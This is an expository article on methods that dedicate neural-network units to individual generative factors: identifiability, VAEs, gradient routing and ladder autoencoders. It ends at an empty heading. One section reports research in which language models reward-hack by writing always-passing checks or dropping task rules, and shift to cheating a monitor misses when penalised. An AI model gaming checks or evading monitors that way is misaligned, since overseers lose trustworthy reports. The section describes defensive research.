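# Dedicating hidden units to individual generative factors in neural networks

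## What it means to give a hidden unit one factor, and why data alone cannot do it

Each hidden unit in a neural network holds a number computed from the numbers in the layer before. Usually nobody decides what a given unit represents. Training adjusts the connections until the output is good enough, and information about one property, such as the angle of a face, tends to be spread over many units that also carry other information. Research going back to the late 1980s tries to make a chosen hidden unit, or a small group of them, carry only one of the quantities that produced the data. Such a network would be easier to interpret and control, because changing one unit would change only one property.

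### Factors, units and blocks

A computer program might draw a coloured square on a black background from two numbers, the square's horizontal position and its colour on a scale from blue to red. Position and colour are the generative factors, the variables that helped produce the data. The program is the generating process, a rule f that turns the factors z = (z₁, z₂) into an image x = f(z). With real photographs, nobody has the program, so researchers must work backwards from the images alone.

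The usual tool for this is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder maps an image to a handful of numbers, held in the latent units, and the decoder maps those numbers back to an image as close as possible to the original. If the images vary only in position and colour, two latent units are just enough to represent them, and the network has to encode both factors in some form to reproduce the images well. The training loss measures only how well the copy matches the original, so it does not favour one form over another if both allow equally good copies.

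A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a second demand. For each image its encoder gives a small cloud of latent values, described by a mean and a spread for each unit, and the loss penalises the distance between that cloud and a fixed distribution, normally a standard Gaussian (bell curve) for each unit, independent of the others. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the first term rewards faithful copies and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's cloud q lies from the fixed distribution p. Once the latent values follow a known distribution, one can draw fresh values from it and decode them into new images.

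A representation is disentangled when each unit depends on exactly one generative factor, regardless of the order of the units. If the colour unit also changes when the square moves, it has leakage, meaning that it carries information about a factor that should be represented elsewhere. Some factors need more than one unit. For example, a full description of a colour takes three numbers. If the image contains two squares, one may also want to keep all the information about the first separate from all the information about the second. In these cases, the goal is to give each factor or object its own block, which is a group of latent units. This requirement is weaker because information can be mixed among the units within a block, as long as it isn't mixed between blocks.

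In *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020) use "architecture disentanglement" for a different procedure, splitting an already trained classifier into parts, one for each class.

### From independent codes to generative factors

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow and two co-workers gave an early version of the aim in 1989, which they called a factorial code. It describes each data vector without losing information, and its components are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the rest. For binary units, they proposed searching for the lossless code with the smallest sum of the units' entropies, where entropy measures unpredictability in bits. This sum is never less than the entropy of the whole code, and equals it only if the units are independent.

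In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, which pairs each hidden unit with a predictor. The predictor learns to output the unit's value from the values of the other units, while the unit learns to take values that the predictor gets wrong. At the global optimum, the units form a factorial code.

Both proposals aim at independence, and neither refers to the factors that produced the data. Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent made those factors central in their 2013 review of representation learning. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues take from that review the intuition that a representation should separate the distinct, informative factors of variation, so that a change in one factor changes one element of the representation. They add that no formal definition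 of disentanglement is widely accepted.

The older aim of making latent units independent does not guarantee the newer aim of giving each unit one factor. Even if the program draws position and colour independently, two independent latent units need not represent position and colour.

### Why a perfect fit leaves the factors open

Let v be any invertible map from pairs of numbers to pairs of numbers. Feed the inverse image of the factors, u = v⁻¹(z), to a new decoder g that first applies v and then f. The result is

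g(u) = f(v(v⁻¹(z))) = f(z) = x.

The decoder g produces exactly the same images as the original program, but its latent values may mix position and colour so thoroughly that neither is recognisable. Each invertible v gives one such decoder, and an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error could have learned any of them.

A VAE looks safer, because it prescribes how the latent values should be distributed and most maps v would upset that distribution. Unfortunately some do not. Suppose that position z₁ and colour z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, measured from the centre of the image and from the middle of the colour scale, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

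u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ are again two independent standard Gaussians. This also follows without algebra, because the density of the pair depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation doesn't change. If u₂ stays at zero while u₁ rises from 0 to 1.41, the square moves one unit to the right and also becomes one unit redder. The code is factorial, matches the prescribed distribution and reproduces every image, but neither unit represents position or colour alone.

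Statisticians have known this for decades as the rotation problem of factor analysis. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use it to introduce identifiability. Loosely put, factors are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly recovers them, up to reordering and relabelling of their values. Gaussian factors in a linear model are not identifiable. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is real and does not come from a weakness in the proofs.

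If the process that generates the data is linear and the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the rotational symmetry disappears, and independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the factors up to order, scale and sign. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. These assumptions about the factors are not enough when the process is nonlinear, as it is when a scene is turned into pixels. Darmois showed this in 1952 with a construction simple enough to carry out on the coloured square.

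Suppose position and colour are independent and each uniform between 0 and 1, so neither is Gaussian. The first new variable is an image's rank among all images by the sum of its position and colour, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The second is its rank by position among images with the same sum, from 0 for the leftmost to 1 for the rightmost. This second rank is uniform whatever the sum, so it is independent of the first. The two new variables therefore have exactly the same distribution as position and colour, and they are sufficient to rebuild every image. A square at position 0.3 with colour 0.5 gets the values 0.32 and 0.375. Changing only its colour, to 0.2, changes both values, to 0.125 and 0.6.

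The recipe can start with any other smooth mixture instead of the sum, and each gives a different pair of independent variables. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised the construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* and proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted.

Locatello and colleagues state the result in terms of disentanglement. They prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible maps from the factor space to itself that leave the distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere (∂vᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). If a method trained only on images finds a perfectly disentangled representation, the same images could have come from a second process whose factors are mixtures of all the original ones. The representation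 would be completely entangled with respect to those factors. Because the data are the same in both cases, the method cannot be right in both.

The theorem covers factors that are independent of one another, though its authors expect it to extend to others. It is also about arbitrary generating processes, whereas real ones may well have structure that a network could exploit. Experiments are needed to determine whether current methods do exploit it.

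### Putting a number on separation

Experiments need a score, and the common scores all need to know the true factors, which is why researchers compute them on artificial images.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed the mutual information gap in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The gap for a factor is the mutual information between it and the most informative latent unit, minus that for the second most informative unit, divided by the factor's entropy. The score is the average gap across factors and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the square has four equally likely positions (2 bits of entropy) and two equally likely colours (1 bit). Unit A holds 1.8 bits about position and 0.1 about colour, while unit B holds 0.2 bits about position and 0.7 about colour. The gap is (1.8 − 0.2)/2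 = 0.8 for position and (0.7 − 0.1)/1 = 0.6 for colour, so the score is 0.7.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) uses three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). To compute them, one trains a predictor for each factor on the latent units and measures how much each unit contributes to it. A unit's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its contributions, expressed as shares across the factors and scaled so that an even split gives 0. The overall score weights the units by their importance. Even modest leakage lowers the score sharply. With two factors, a unit whose contributions are split 90 to 10 scores only 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor and falls when several units share it. Informativeness measures how well the predictors perform. A later extension, *DCI-ES*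 (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), connects these scores with identifiability and adds a measure of how much predictor capacity is needed to read out the factors.

Papers on identifiability mostly report the mean correlation coefficient. This is the average absolute correlation between paired latent units and factors, with the one-to-one pairing chosen to maximize the total. Rank correlations, or a regression fitted first, allow for units that encode a factor on a nonlinear scale.

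The scores disagree on the rotated Gaussian code. Each unit holds half a bit about position and half a bit about colour, so the mutual information gap is 0. DCI disentanglement, computed from a linear predictor, is also 0. The mean correlation coefficient is 0.71, which looks like partial success although the code has separated nothing. *FAVAE* (2019), a paper on separating factors in sequences, points out that the mutual information gap can be misleading too. If one latent unit holds all the factors and the others are empty, the gap is high because the second most informative unit for each factor holds no information about it. The gap and completeness also need adjustment before they can be used on blocks of units. If two units in one block both carry the position of the square, the gap for position shrinks towards zero although no information has leaked between blocks.

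### Twelve thousand models

When Locatello and colleagues began their experiment, most methods for disentangling without labels were VAEs with an extra penalty. The best known, the β-VAE of Irina Higgins and colleagues (2017), multiplies the divergence term in the VAE objective by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the latent values harder towards independent Gaussians. Chen and colleagues split that term into three parts: the information that the latent values carry about the image, the statistical dependence among the latent units (the total correlation), and the deviation of each unit from its prescribed distribution. They attributed the β-VAE's successes to the penalty on total correlation, and built a method that increases the penalty on that part alone. But the total correlation is zero for both the rotated Gaussian code and the true factors, so this penalty by itself cannot distinguish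 them.

Locatello and colleagues trained β-VAE and five related methods on seven data sets of images with known factors, including simple two-dimensional shapes, rendered cars and photographed toys. On each data set, they ran every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength (the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data). This produced 12,600 models, all with the same convolutional architecture and ten latent units.

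Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of objective explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a bad setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed.

Reconstruction error, the divergence term and other quantities that one can compute without labels showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores, so one cannot rely on them to recognise a lucky run. Good settings also transferred poorly between data sets. Settings chosen with labels on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials on a different data set, where chance would give about 50%. With the same data set and score but a new seed, the figure was 80.7%. A user can therefore find a good setting with labels but has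 little basis for choosing one without them.

The penalties made the sampled latent values uncorrelated, as intended. But in all but one method, the mean values, which people use as the representation, generally grew more correlated as the penalty rose. Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task, though the authors warn that few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) expanded the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, including real images of a robot arm, and came to the same conclusions.

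The authors acknowledge that the six methods might have done better with other penalty strengths. A more important limitation is that they kept the network's design fixed to isolate the effect of the penalties. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a penalty that encourages independence, but it doesn't show what a different architecture could do.

### Two ways out

The argument against identifiability depends on there being many maps v that change neither the data nor anything the model assumes. We can reduce their number by changing either the data or the model's assumptions.

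One way to make the factors recoverable is to assume more about their distribution. Independence between position and colour is a single condition, which Darmois's construction easily satisfies. If the images form a film, the position at one moment must also be independent of the colour a moment earlier or later, which adds many more conditions. An extra observed variable, such as the day on which someone took each image, also adds conditions if the factors are distributed differently from day to day. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves that hidden units then recover the independent factors, each up to an invertible rescaling, in the limit of infinite data. The proof assumes that the extra variable affects the distributions of the factors strongly and in sufficiently varied ways, and the paper does not treat this assumption as weak.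 Labels for the factors themselves supply the missing information directly.

The other place to add a constraint is the decoder. A map v is a problem only if the model can express the scrambled decoder, v followed by f. Suppose the wiring lets the first latent unit affect only the square's position and the second only its colour. The rotated code would need a decoder in which both units move the square, which this wiring rules out. The only remaining maps relabel position and colour separately, so each factor stays in its own unit. This makes the factors identifiable without labels or a film.

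A restriction on the mixing process can be too tight or too loose. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example of a mild-sounding restriction that forces the whole process to be linear: small changes in different factors must always move the data in perpendicular directions, each by an amount equal to the change. A looser restriction can fail to determine the factors. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recounts Hyvärinen and Pajunen's proof that under angle-preserving maps, which are a richer class, two factors are recoverable only up to a rotation. The 2022 paper itself proves full recovery, up to order and rescaling, from other assumptions on the mixing process alone.

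Most architectural constraints follow this second route. They remove connections from the network, make the decoder add up separately drawn parts, or replace some of the decoder's layers with a known equation. Others limit the values a unit can take, for example to a short list of levels or to non-negative numbers. These belong with the first route because they amount to assumptions about the factors.

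Either way, the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. If a red lamp stands at the right-hand edge of the scene, the square looks redder the further right it is. The network with one unit for place and one for colour can still reproduce every image perfectly, but its second unit must then hold the colour the camera records, which combines the paint with the light of the lamp. That unit therefore depends on the square's position as well as its paint. The reconstruction error is still zero, so it cannot be used to detect this.

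## Assigning factors to chosen neurons during training

If a photographer turns a head between pictures while keeping the camera and lamp fixed, they know that only the pose changed, even without measuring any angles. This knowledge is weaker than a label for every factor, but it can rule out many of the codes that mix the factors together and fit the images equally well. *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues, 2015) used it to reserve single latent units for pose and lighting. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, uses labels to determine which part of a network can learn from which example.

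### One changing variable per mini-batch

Kulkarni and colleagues trained a VAE to encode an image as the kind of scene description that a graphics program renders. Their encoder reduces a 150 × 150 pixel image to 200 latent values. For faces, they reserved one unit for azimuth (how far the head is turned sideways), one for elevation (how far it is tilted up or down relative to the camera) and one for the direction of the light. The other 197 units form a block for everything else, including identity, shape, texture and expression.

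Neural networks usually learn from mini-batches, small groups of examples that they process together before each update of the weights. Here each mini-batch varies only one thing. An azimuth batch shows one face in one light at different angles, while a batch for the large block shows many faces with the same pose and light. A training step goes as follows:

1. Choose at random azimuth, elevation, lamp direction or the large block, and take a mini-batch in which only that varies.
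2. Encode every image, and average each latent unit's values over the batch.
3. Keep the values of the chosen unit or block, and replace every other latent value by its batch average. The authors call this clamping.
4. Decode the result, measure the error and send gradients back through the decoder. A gradient tells how the loss would respond to a small change in a value, and training moves the value the opposite way.
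5. Pass on the gradient of the chosen unit or block unchanged. Replace the gradient of every clamped unit by a small multiple of the difference between its original value and the batch average. A factor of 1/100 worked well.
6. Continue back through the encoder with these gradients.

The network never receives the true angle as a target. Extensive testing led to a training mix of one azimuth batch, one elevation batch and one lighting batch for every ten that vary the large block, which has much more to learn.

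The table follows an azimuth batch of three images through a network with only three latent units. The numbers are invented.

| Image | Encoder output (azimuth, light, identity) | Decoder input | Gradients for light and identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned left | −0.8, 0.4, 1.0 | −0.8, 0.6, 1.0 | −0.002, 0 |
| Facing forward | 0.1, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0.002 |
| Turned right | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.002, −0.002 |

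The light unit has leakage, since its value rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as the head turns. Clamping removes this variation from the decoder's input. The decoder's three inputs now differ only in the azimuth unit, so it can draw three different poses only by using that unit. Training also pushes the encoder to put the angle in the azimuth unit, because the reconstruction error reaches the encoder only through that unit. Encoding the angle anywhere else would not improve the reconstructions.

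The small gradients in the last column reduce the leakage. They raise the light value of the first image slightly and lower that of the third, so that over many batches the light unit stops responding to the turning head. Without them, the light unit would get no signal from azimuth batches and could go on changing with the pose. The gradients have to be small because large ones can outweigh the reconstruction objective.

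Clamping also causes errors with the rotated code for the coloured square, in which each unit holds an even mixture of position and colour. Take three squares at positions −1, 0 and 1, all with colour 0. The second unit has the values 0.71, 0 and −0.71, and clamping sets them all to 0. The decoder that undoes the rotation then draws the leftmost square with position −0.5 and colour −0.5, instead of −1 and 0. A different decoder could draw this batch correctly, but it would make mistakes on batches in which only the colour changes. Grouping the images therefore gives the rotated code an error that training can reduce.

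The method does not fix the scale on which the azimuth unit represents the angle, or how the 197 units of the large block mix identity, texture and expression. Kulkarni and colleagues do not prove that training will reach the intended code, so the evidence for the method comes from their experiments.

### Turning faces and chairs

The face experiment used about 12,000 batches of 20 images, all rendered from a three-dimensional face model. After training, Kulkarni and colleagues could relight a face or change its pose by encoding a single picture, changing one latent value and decoding the result, without changing the other 199 values. They also plotted the units' values against the true angles for a sample of test images and found that the encoder predicted all three variables reasonably well. However, the azimuth unit's value jumped at 0°, where the face looks straight ahead. The encoder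 seemed to process left and right profiles separately.

To find out what the training procedure contributed, they trained an otherwise identical network in the normal way. Since none of its units had an assigned role, they encoded an azimuth batch, picked the unit whose value varied most and used it to turn the face. They concluded from the resulting pictures that explicit separation is critical for drawing new views, but gave no score for the comparison. The comparison also doesn't show whether the normal network represents the angle less accurately, because changing one unit would fail just as badly if the network encoded the angle precisely across twenty units.

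The chair experiment used 1,357 computer models, each rendered from 30 directions at two elevations. About 1,200 chairs were used for training and the remaining 150 for testing. One unit represented the azimuth and the other 199 represented everything else. The mean squared error on the test chairs was 0.000277 on a grey scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about 1.7% of the range. This error was measured on reconstructions of the input view, and generating new views is harder. Some chairs turned smoothly as the azimuth unit was changed, but others had distinct images for only a few angles, which the paper compares to "keyframes". The network must also infer hidden parts, such as whether a chair seen from one side has arms. In addition, a single number cannot represent a full rotation without a discontinuity.

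Both data sets came from rendering software, which makes it easy to vary one thing and hold everything else fixed. Kulkarni and colleagues report no test with wrongly grouped batches, but the procedure suggests that if the lamp moved whenever the head turned, the decoder would have only one changing number from which to reproduce both changes. It could reduce the error by using the azimuth unit for both, while the pull towards the average would train the light unit not to respond to the lamp. As with the red lamp and the coloured square, the copies could still be good despite the mistake.

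The preprint of *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (2015) also notes a limit on the scenes the method can handle. The method's latent values are continuous, whereas real scenes contain an unknown number of objects that move in and out of view.

### Blocking gradients and leaving values alone

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls learning by changing only the backward pass, which computes how each unit affected the loss. Every unit still computes its value as usual, and the rest of the network can use it.

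Suppose that unit v passes its output to several later units u. Ordinary backpropagation adds up the effects of v on the loss through all of them. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight α, which depends on the training example:

routed gradient at v = Σᵤ α(v,u) × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v.

If v affects the loss through two later units, with contributions of 0.3 and 0.2, its ordinary gradient is 0.5. Setting the weight on the second contribution to 0 reduces the gradient to 0.3. If both weights are 0, the parameters that produce v receive no gradient from this example, even though v still affects the prediction. The user can choose the weights for each image, document or word. Most of the experiments use only weights of 0 and 1, and apply them in a few layers.

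In the simplest experiment, an autoencoder with 32 latent units learned to copy handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Cloud and colleagues let images of 0 to 4 train only the top 16 units and images of 5 to 9 only the bottom 16. They also penalized large latent values and correlations between the two halves.

To check the split, they trained an extra decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting this training affect the code. A high error on 0 to 4 means the bottom half holds little information about those digits. The table gives the mean absolute error per pixel, averaged over 20 runs.

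| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without the correlation penalty | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only on 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only on 5–9, with a penalty on size | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and both penalties, the extra decoder produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. In the fifth row, an autoencoder that had never trained on a 3 still encoded 3s well enough for a new decoder to reconstruct them, presumably because strokes and curves occur in all digits. Routing alone is therefore not enough, because controlling which examples train a unit does not control what information the unit carries.

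The penalty on size closes this gap. For an image of a 3, routing blocks the reconstruction gradient at the bottom half, but not the gradient from the penalty. Any nonzero value there adds to the loss, and those units receive no reconstruction gradient to offset it, so training pushes the value towards zero. The last row shows that the penalty achieves much of the separation even without routing. Routing makes it possible to train one network on all the digits while keeping them apart.

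Each half holds everything about its own digits. If handwriting varies in slant, the slant of a 3 goes into the top half and the slant of a 7 into the bottom half. In the inverse graphics network, by contrast, one unit holds the azimuth of every face. Gradient routing separates examples by label, so it isolates a generative factor only if the labels correspond to one.

Cloud and colleagues regard the separation of digits as "unnatural", and say it requires a specific setup and heavy regularisation. Most other ways of dividing the digits gave similar errors but less striking pictures. When they repeated the experiment with an image classifier for 100 kinds of object, the halves again specialised, but accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that routing caused this loss, rather than the penalty.

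### A single coordinate for California

The same group trained a language model with 303 million parameters and tried to put one concept on one coordinate of its residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps for each position in the text. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and its individual coordinates usually have no clear meaning. Wherever the next word was "California", the group blocked the gradients to every coordinate except the first in layers 6 to 18.

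After training, they ranked the model's vocabulary by how closely each word's output direction lined up with that coordinate. "California" came first, and the top ten also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", although they had routed none of these other words. Subtracting 30 from the coordinate partway through the network made the model write about California and other states.

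Changing one number can thus steer the topic, but that number does not represent only California, since the 300 closest words also include Kyoto, Jesus, "villain" and "timeout". The evidence for steering is a few text samples, with no measure of how often it worked or what else it changed.

### How unlabelled examples end up in the same place

Oregon's appearance on the California coordinate is an example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that routing first creates useful features in the chosen region. Because the region takes part in every prediction, those features also reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, which puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features.

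They tested this with 400,000 children's stories, about a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They added 64 units to each of five layers in a small language model, and routed words typical of the tree stories to these units. After training, they deleted the units, retrained the model very briefly on other stories and measured how much worse it had become at predicting tree stories. For some models, they labeled only a fraction of the tree stories and treated the rest as ordinary stories.

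With incomplete labels, routing removed more of the model's ability to predict tree stories than training from scratch without the labelled stories, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. With complete labels, leaving the stories out had the most lasting effect. A design called DEMix, which gives labelled and unlabelled stories separate modules, failed unless every tree story had a label. This fits the proposed explanation, because DEMix's tree module never helps predict unlabelled stories and so cannot absorb anything from them.

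For the most typical words, such as "tree", the group used a weight of −0.75 in the original units, so those units learned to predict the words less well. Deleting the new units might therefore expose the effect of this negative training. Preliminary measurements suggested otherwise, because the damage appeared on words in tree stories that the group had not routed. A larger model with 700 million parameters gave a similar result on a specialised subject. After deletion and brief retraining, its loss rose by 0.182 on that subject and by 0.032 on general text. The rise on the subject was still 0.171 when the routed words were excluded.

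The deletion also damaged the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. In one sample about a girl called Lily, the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

A feature can also become concentrated in one component without being assigned to it. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) analyse a toy transformer with three input features and three attention heads, which gather information from the input in parallel. The model adds up the heads' contributions to make its prediction, so it can fit the data equally well however each feature is divided among the heads. They prove that training from sufficiently small random weights nevertheless concentrates each feature in a single head. Each head's contribution depends on a product of small weights and grows faster as it gets larger. One head therefore outgrows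 the others and removes the error they could have learned from.

Each feature is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the others, so the probability that all three end up in different heads is only 2/9. The proof also assumes that the features are already separated, because it supplies each one as its own coordinate and prevents the heads from mixing them. It therefore shows where a feature will end up but not how a network could discover it.

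Competition of this kind could also explain absorption, though routing gives the chosen region an early advantage. Because the region is chosen in advance, researchers don't have to search for it after training. Nguyen and colleagues, who wanted to find heads whose removal would improve a real language model's performance on a task, had to test all 576 heads separately and then combinations of the best ten.

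### Removing unwanted behaviour after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Problems arise when the reward can't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Cloud and colleagues built a small example in which a program should walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5 × 5 grid. The reward distinguished the two only in some episodes, called supervised here, and the program could see in advance which ones. Ordinary training produced a program that avoided the ghost in supervised episodes and otherwise walked to whichever target was nearer. Routing the supervised episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, then switching off the ghost module, worked much better. With supervision on 5% of the squares, this method did about as well as the alternatives with six times as much.

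Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They assign a way of earning reward to a region, which is not strictly a generative factor, but it tests the same mechanism with flawed labels. They freeze a trained model and add two small sets of new units, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags attempts that earn the reward by cheating. Flagged attempts train only the removable units, at double strength, while all other attempts train both sets. The doubling keeps the total amount of learning roughly constant, so that a flag does not act as a hidden penalty. The kept units also train alone on separate tasks without opportunities to cheat.

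The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers into a target number and return a solution along with code to check it. It could therefore cheat by writing a check that always passes, by removing the rule that each number must be used once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the always-passing check and nothing else.

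Penalising the flagged attempts ended that form of cheating, but the model then removed the rule on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the removable units, it cheated on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model in a version of the task where cheating was impossible. Adding and deleting the same units without routing left the cheating rate at about 22%.

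Absorption is not needed to explain these results. The model got its reward by using the always-passing check and never used the kinds of cheating that the monitor would have missed, so there was little unflagged cheating to absorb.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the model learned from a fixed collection of examples. Half of the coding transcripts used to train a 32-billion-parameter model contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating transcripts were labeled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model with its removable units deleted never did, while the same setup without routing cheated on about 80% of them. However, each method was trained only once, and most methods differed little without the instruction to cheat.

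Ward and colleagues still call their evidence for absorption weak. If the removable units already make cheating likely, the error on unflagged examples is smaller, so every unit learns less from them. This could protect the kept units even if the removable ones did not take a larger share of the learning. This effect is probably not the whole explanation, because removable units trained beforehand on labelled cheating and then frozen worked less well than routing. But exploratory measurements in small models did not find the clear difference in gradient size between the two sets of units that Igor Shilov and others had reported.

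### Missing labels, wrong labels and lost performance

The most direct tests of missing labels used a model with 135 million parameters and six artificial tasks. In one task, the model answered questions about objects and received a small bonus for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor did not recognise "indeed". With penalties, the model learned to use that word. Routing largely removed both the recognised and the unrecognised words.

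Ward and colleagues then made the monitor miss half, three quarters or nine tenths of the cases it could recognise. At every level, models cheated less with routing than with penalties, and routing often reduced cheating considerably even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of these cases. However, the result depends on which cases the monitor can recognise. In a task on adding numbers, swapping the recognised and unrecognised words made the final model cheat about 60% of the time. Routing fails in this way when what the removable units learn from flagged examples does not generalise to unflagged ones.

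These experiments cover cheating that the monitor misses. If the monitor wrongly flagged an honest solution, the same rule would train only the removable units on it, and the model would lose what it had learned from that solution when the developer deleted those units.

Some useful skills are lost even when the labels are correct. Unflagged attempts train both sets of units, so part of what the model needs for the real task can end up in the set that is later deleted. Routing often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalties did. Without extra training of the kept units on their own, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six artificial tasks, although omitting it made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B. In one version of a sorting task, copying the unsorted list earned so much reward that the model never practised sorting, and routing did not change that reward.

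Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, and did not measure how often this happens in practice. Their monitors in reinforcement learning were simple rules, whereas developers may well use another language model as the judge. More generally, Cloud and colleagues note that results depend heavily on which data one routes, to which region and with what weights. They also suspect that simple attempts to give each of many concepts its own region would lead to a high training loss, which would limit how far one could extend the California experiment to a whole network.

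## Decoders that take in each latent at a different depth

To draw the coloured square, a decoder has to determine which pixels lie inside it and then give them a colour. The first step takes more computation than the second. If a latent unit enters the decoder just before the last layer, too little computation follows for that unit to move the square, though it can still change the colour. Some researchers therefore feed each latent unit into the decoder at a different layer. They assume that some factors take more computation than others to turn into pixels, so units that enter early will come to represent shape or viewpoint, and units that enter late will come to represent colour. Training needs neither labels nor grouped images.

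If the late unit cannot move the coloured square, the square's position depends only on the early unit, which rules out the rotated code. But the early unit can still affect colour, since more layers follow it. The decoder could take position from the early unit and colour minus position from the late one, then add position back when it colours the square. If position and colour are independent, these two values are correlated, so requiring independent units excludes this code. In this example, depth and independence together fix the factors up to relabelling, but neither is enough alone.

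### Stacked layers that a model can ignore

An older kind of hierarchy stacks VAEs. Each layer of latent units generates the one below it, and the bottom layer, z₁, generates the image. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) argue in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models* that such a model doesn't need its upper layers.

Their proof starts from a model that has reached the best possible value of the training objective. Its encoder then agrees exactly with its decoder, and its images follow the same distribution as the data. Now encode an image into the bottom layer only, decode a new image from that, and repeat:

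z₁ ~ q(z₁|x), then x ~ p(x|z₁).

At the optimum, both steps draw from the same joint distribution of images and bottom-layer values. The images therefore converge to the data distribution, as long as the chain doesn't get stuck in one part of it. Neither step uses the upper layers. Zhao and colleagues extend the proof to models in which every layer feeds directly into all the layers below. When they trained a three-layer model on handwritten digits, the chain produced digits about as good as those from the whole model.

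They also argue that the usual stacked model is too simple to learn a useful hierarchy. It makes each layer Gaussian given the layers above, but the parts of an object can take several distinct forms, which a single Gaussian describes badly. In their trained models, almost all the visible variation came from the top layer, and the lower layers added only minor local changes. The bottom layer held enough information to draw a digit, but the top layer had already determined most of it.

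### The ladder autoencoder

The alternative that Zhao and colleagues propose, the variational ladder autoencoder, has a single set of latent units with independent Gaussian distributions, as in an ordinary VAE. The hierarchy comes from the wiring. With three blocks of units, often called rungs, the decoder computes

h₃ = f₃(z₃), h₂ = f₂(h₃, z₂), h₁ = f₁(h₂, z₁), image = f₀(h₁),

where each f is a small neural network. The block z₃ passes through four networks on its way to the image and z₁ through only two. The encoder mirrors this, computing z₁ after a few layers and z₃ after many.

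The design rests on the informal assumption that more abstract features need a more expressive network to extract and draw them, and that depth roughly measures expressiveness. The loss has no term for abstraction, but if the top block used its limited capacity for colour, the lower blocks could not encode shape in its place, and the reconstructions would get worse.

On handwritten digits, with two units per block, the bottom block controlled stroke width, the middle block controlled the digit's width and tilt, and the top block mostly controlled which digit it was. On photographs of house numbers, with four blocks, the bottom block controlled the colour scheme, the middle two controlled the shape and identity of the digit, and the top block controlled the general structure of the image. On CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the four blocks controlled, from bottom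 to top, ambient colour, skin and hair colour, identity, and pose.

The evidence is pictures, with no disentanglement scores, and the separation is incomplete. Width and tilt share the middle block, and setting that block to make digits wide produces more 0s than 1s. Since the model draws its blocks independently, the middle block must influence which digit appears. The paper lists as a limitation that the architecture can only learn a hierarchy from simple to complex features.

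### One scale and one shift per segment

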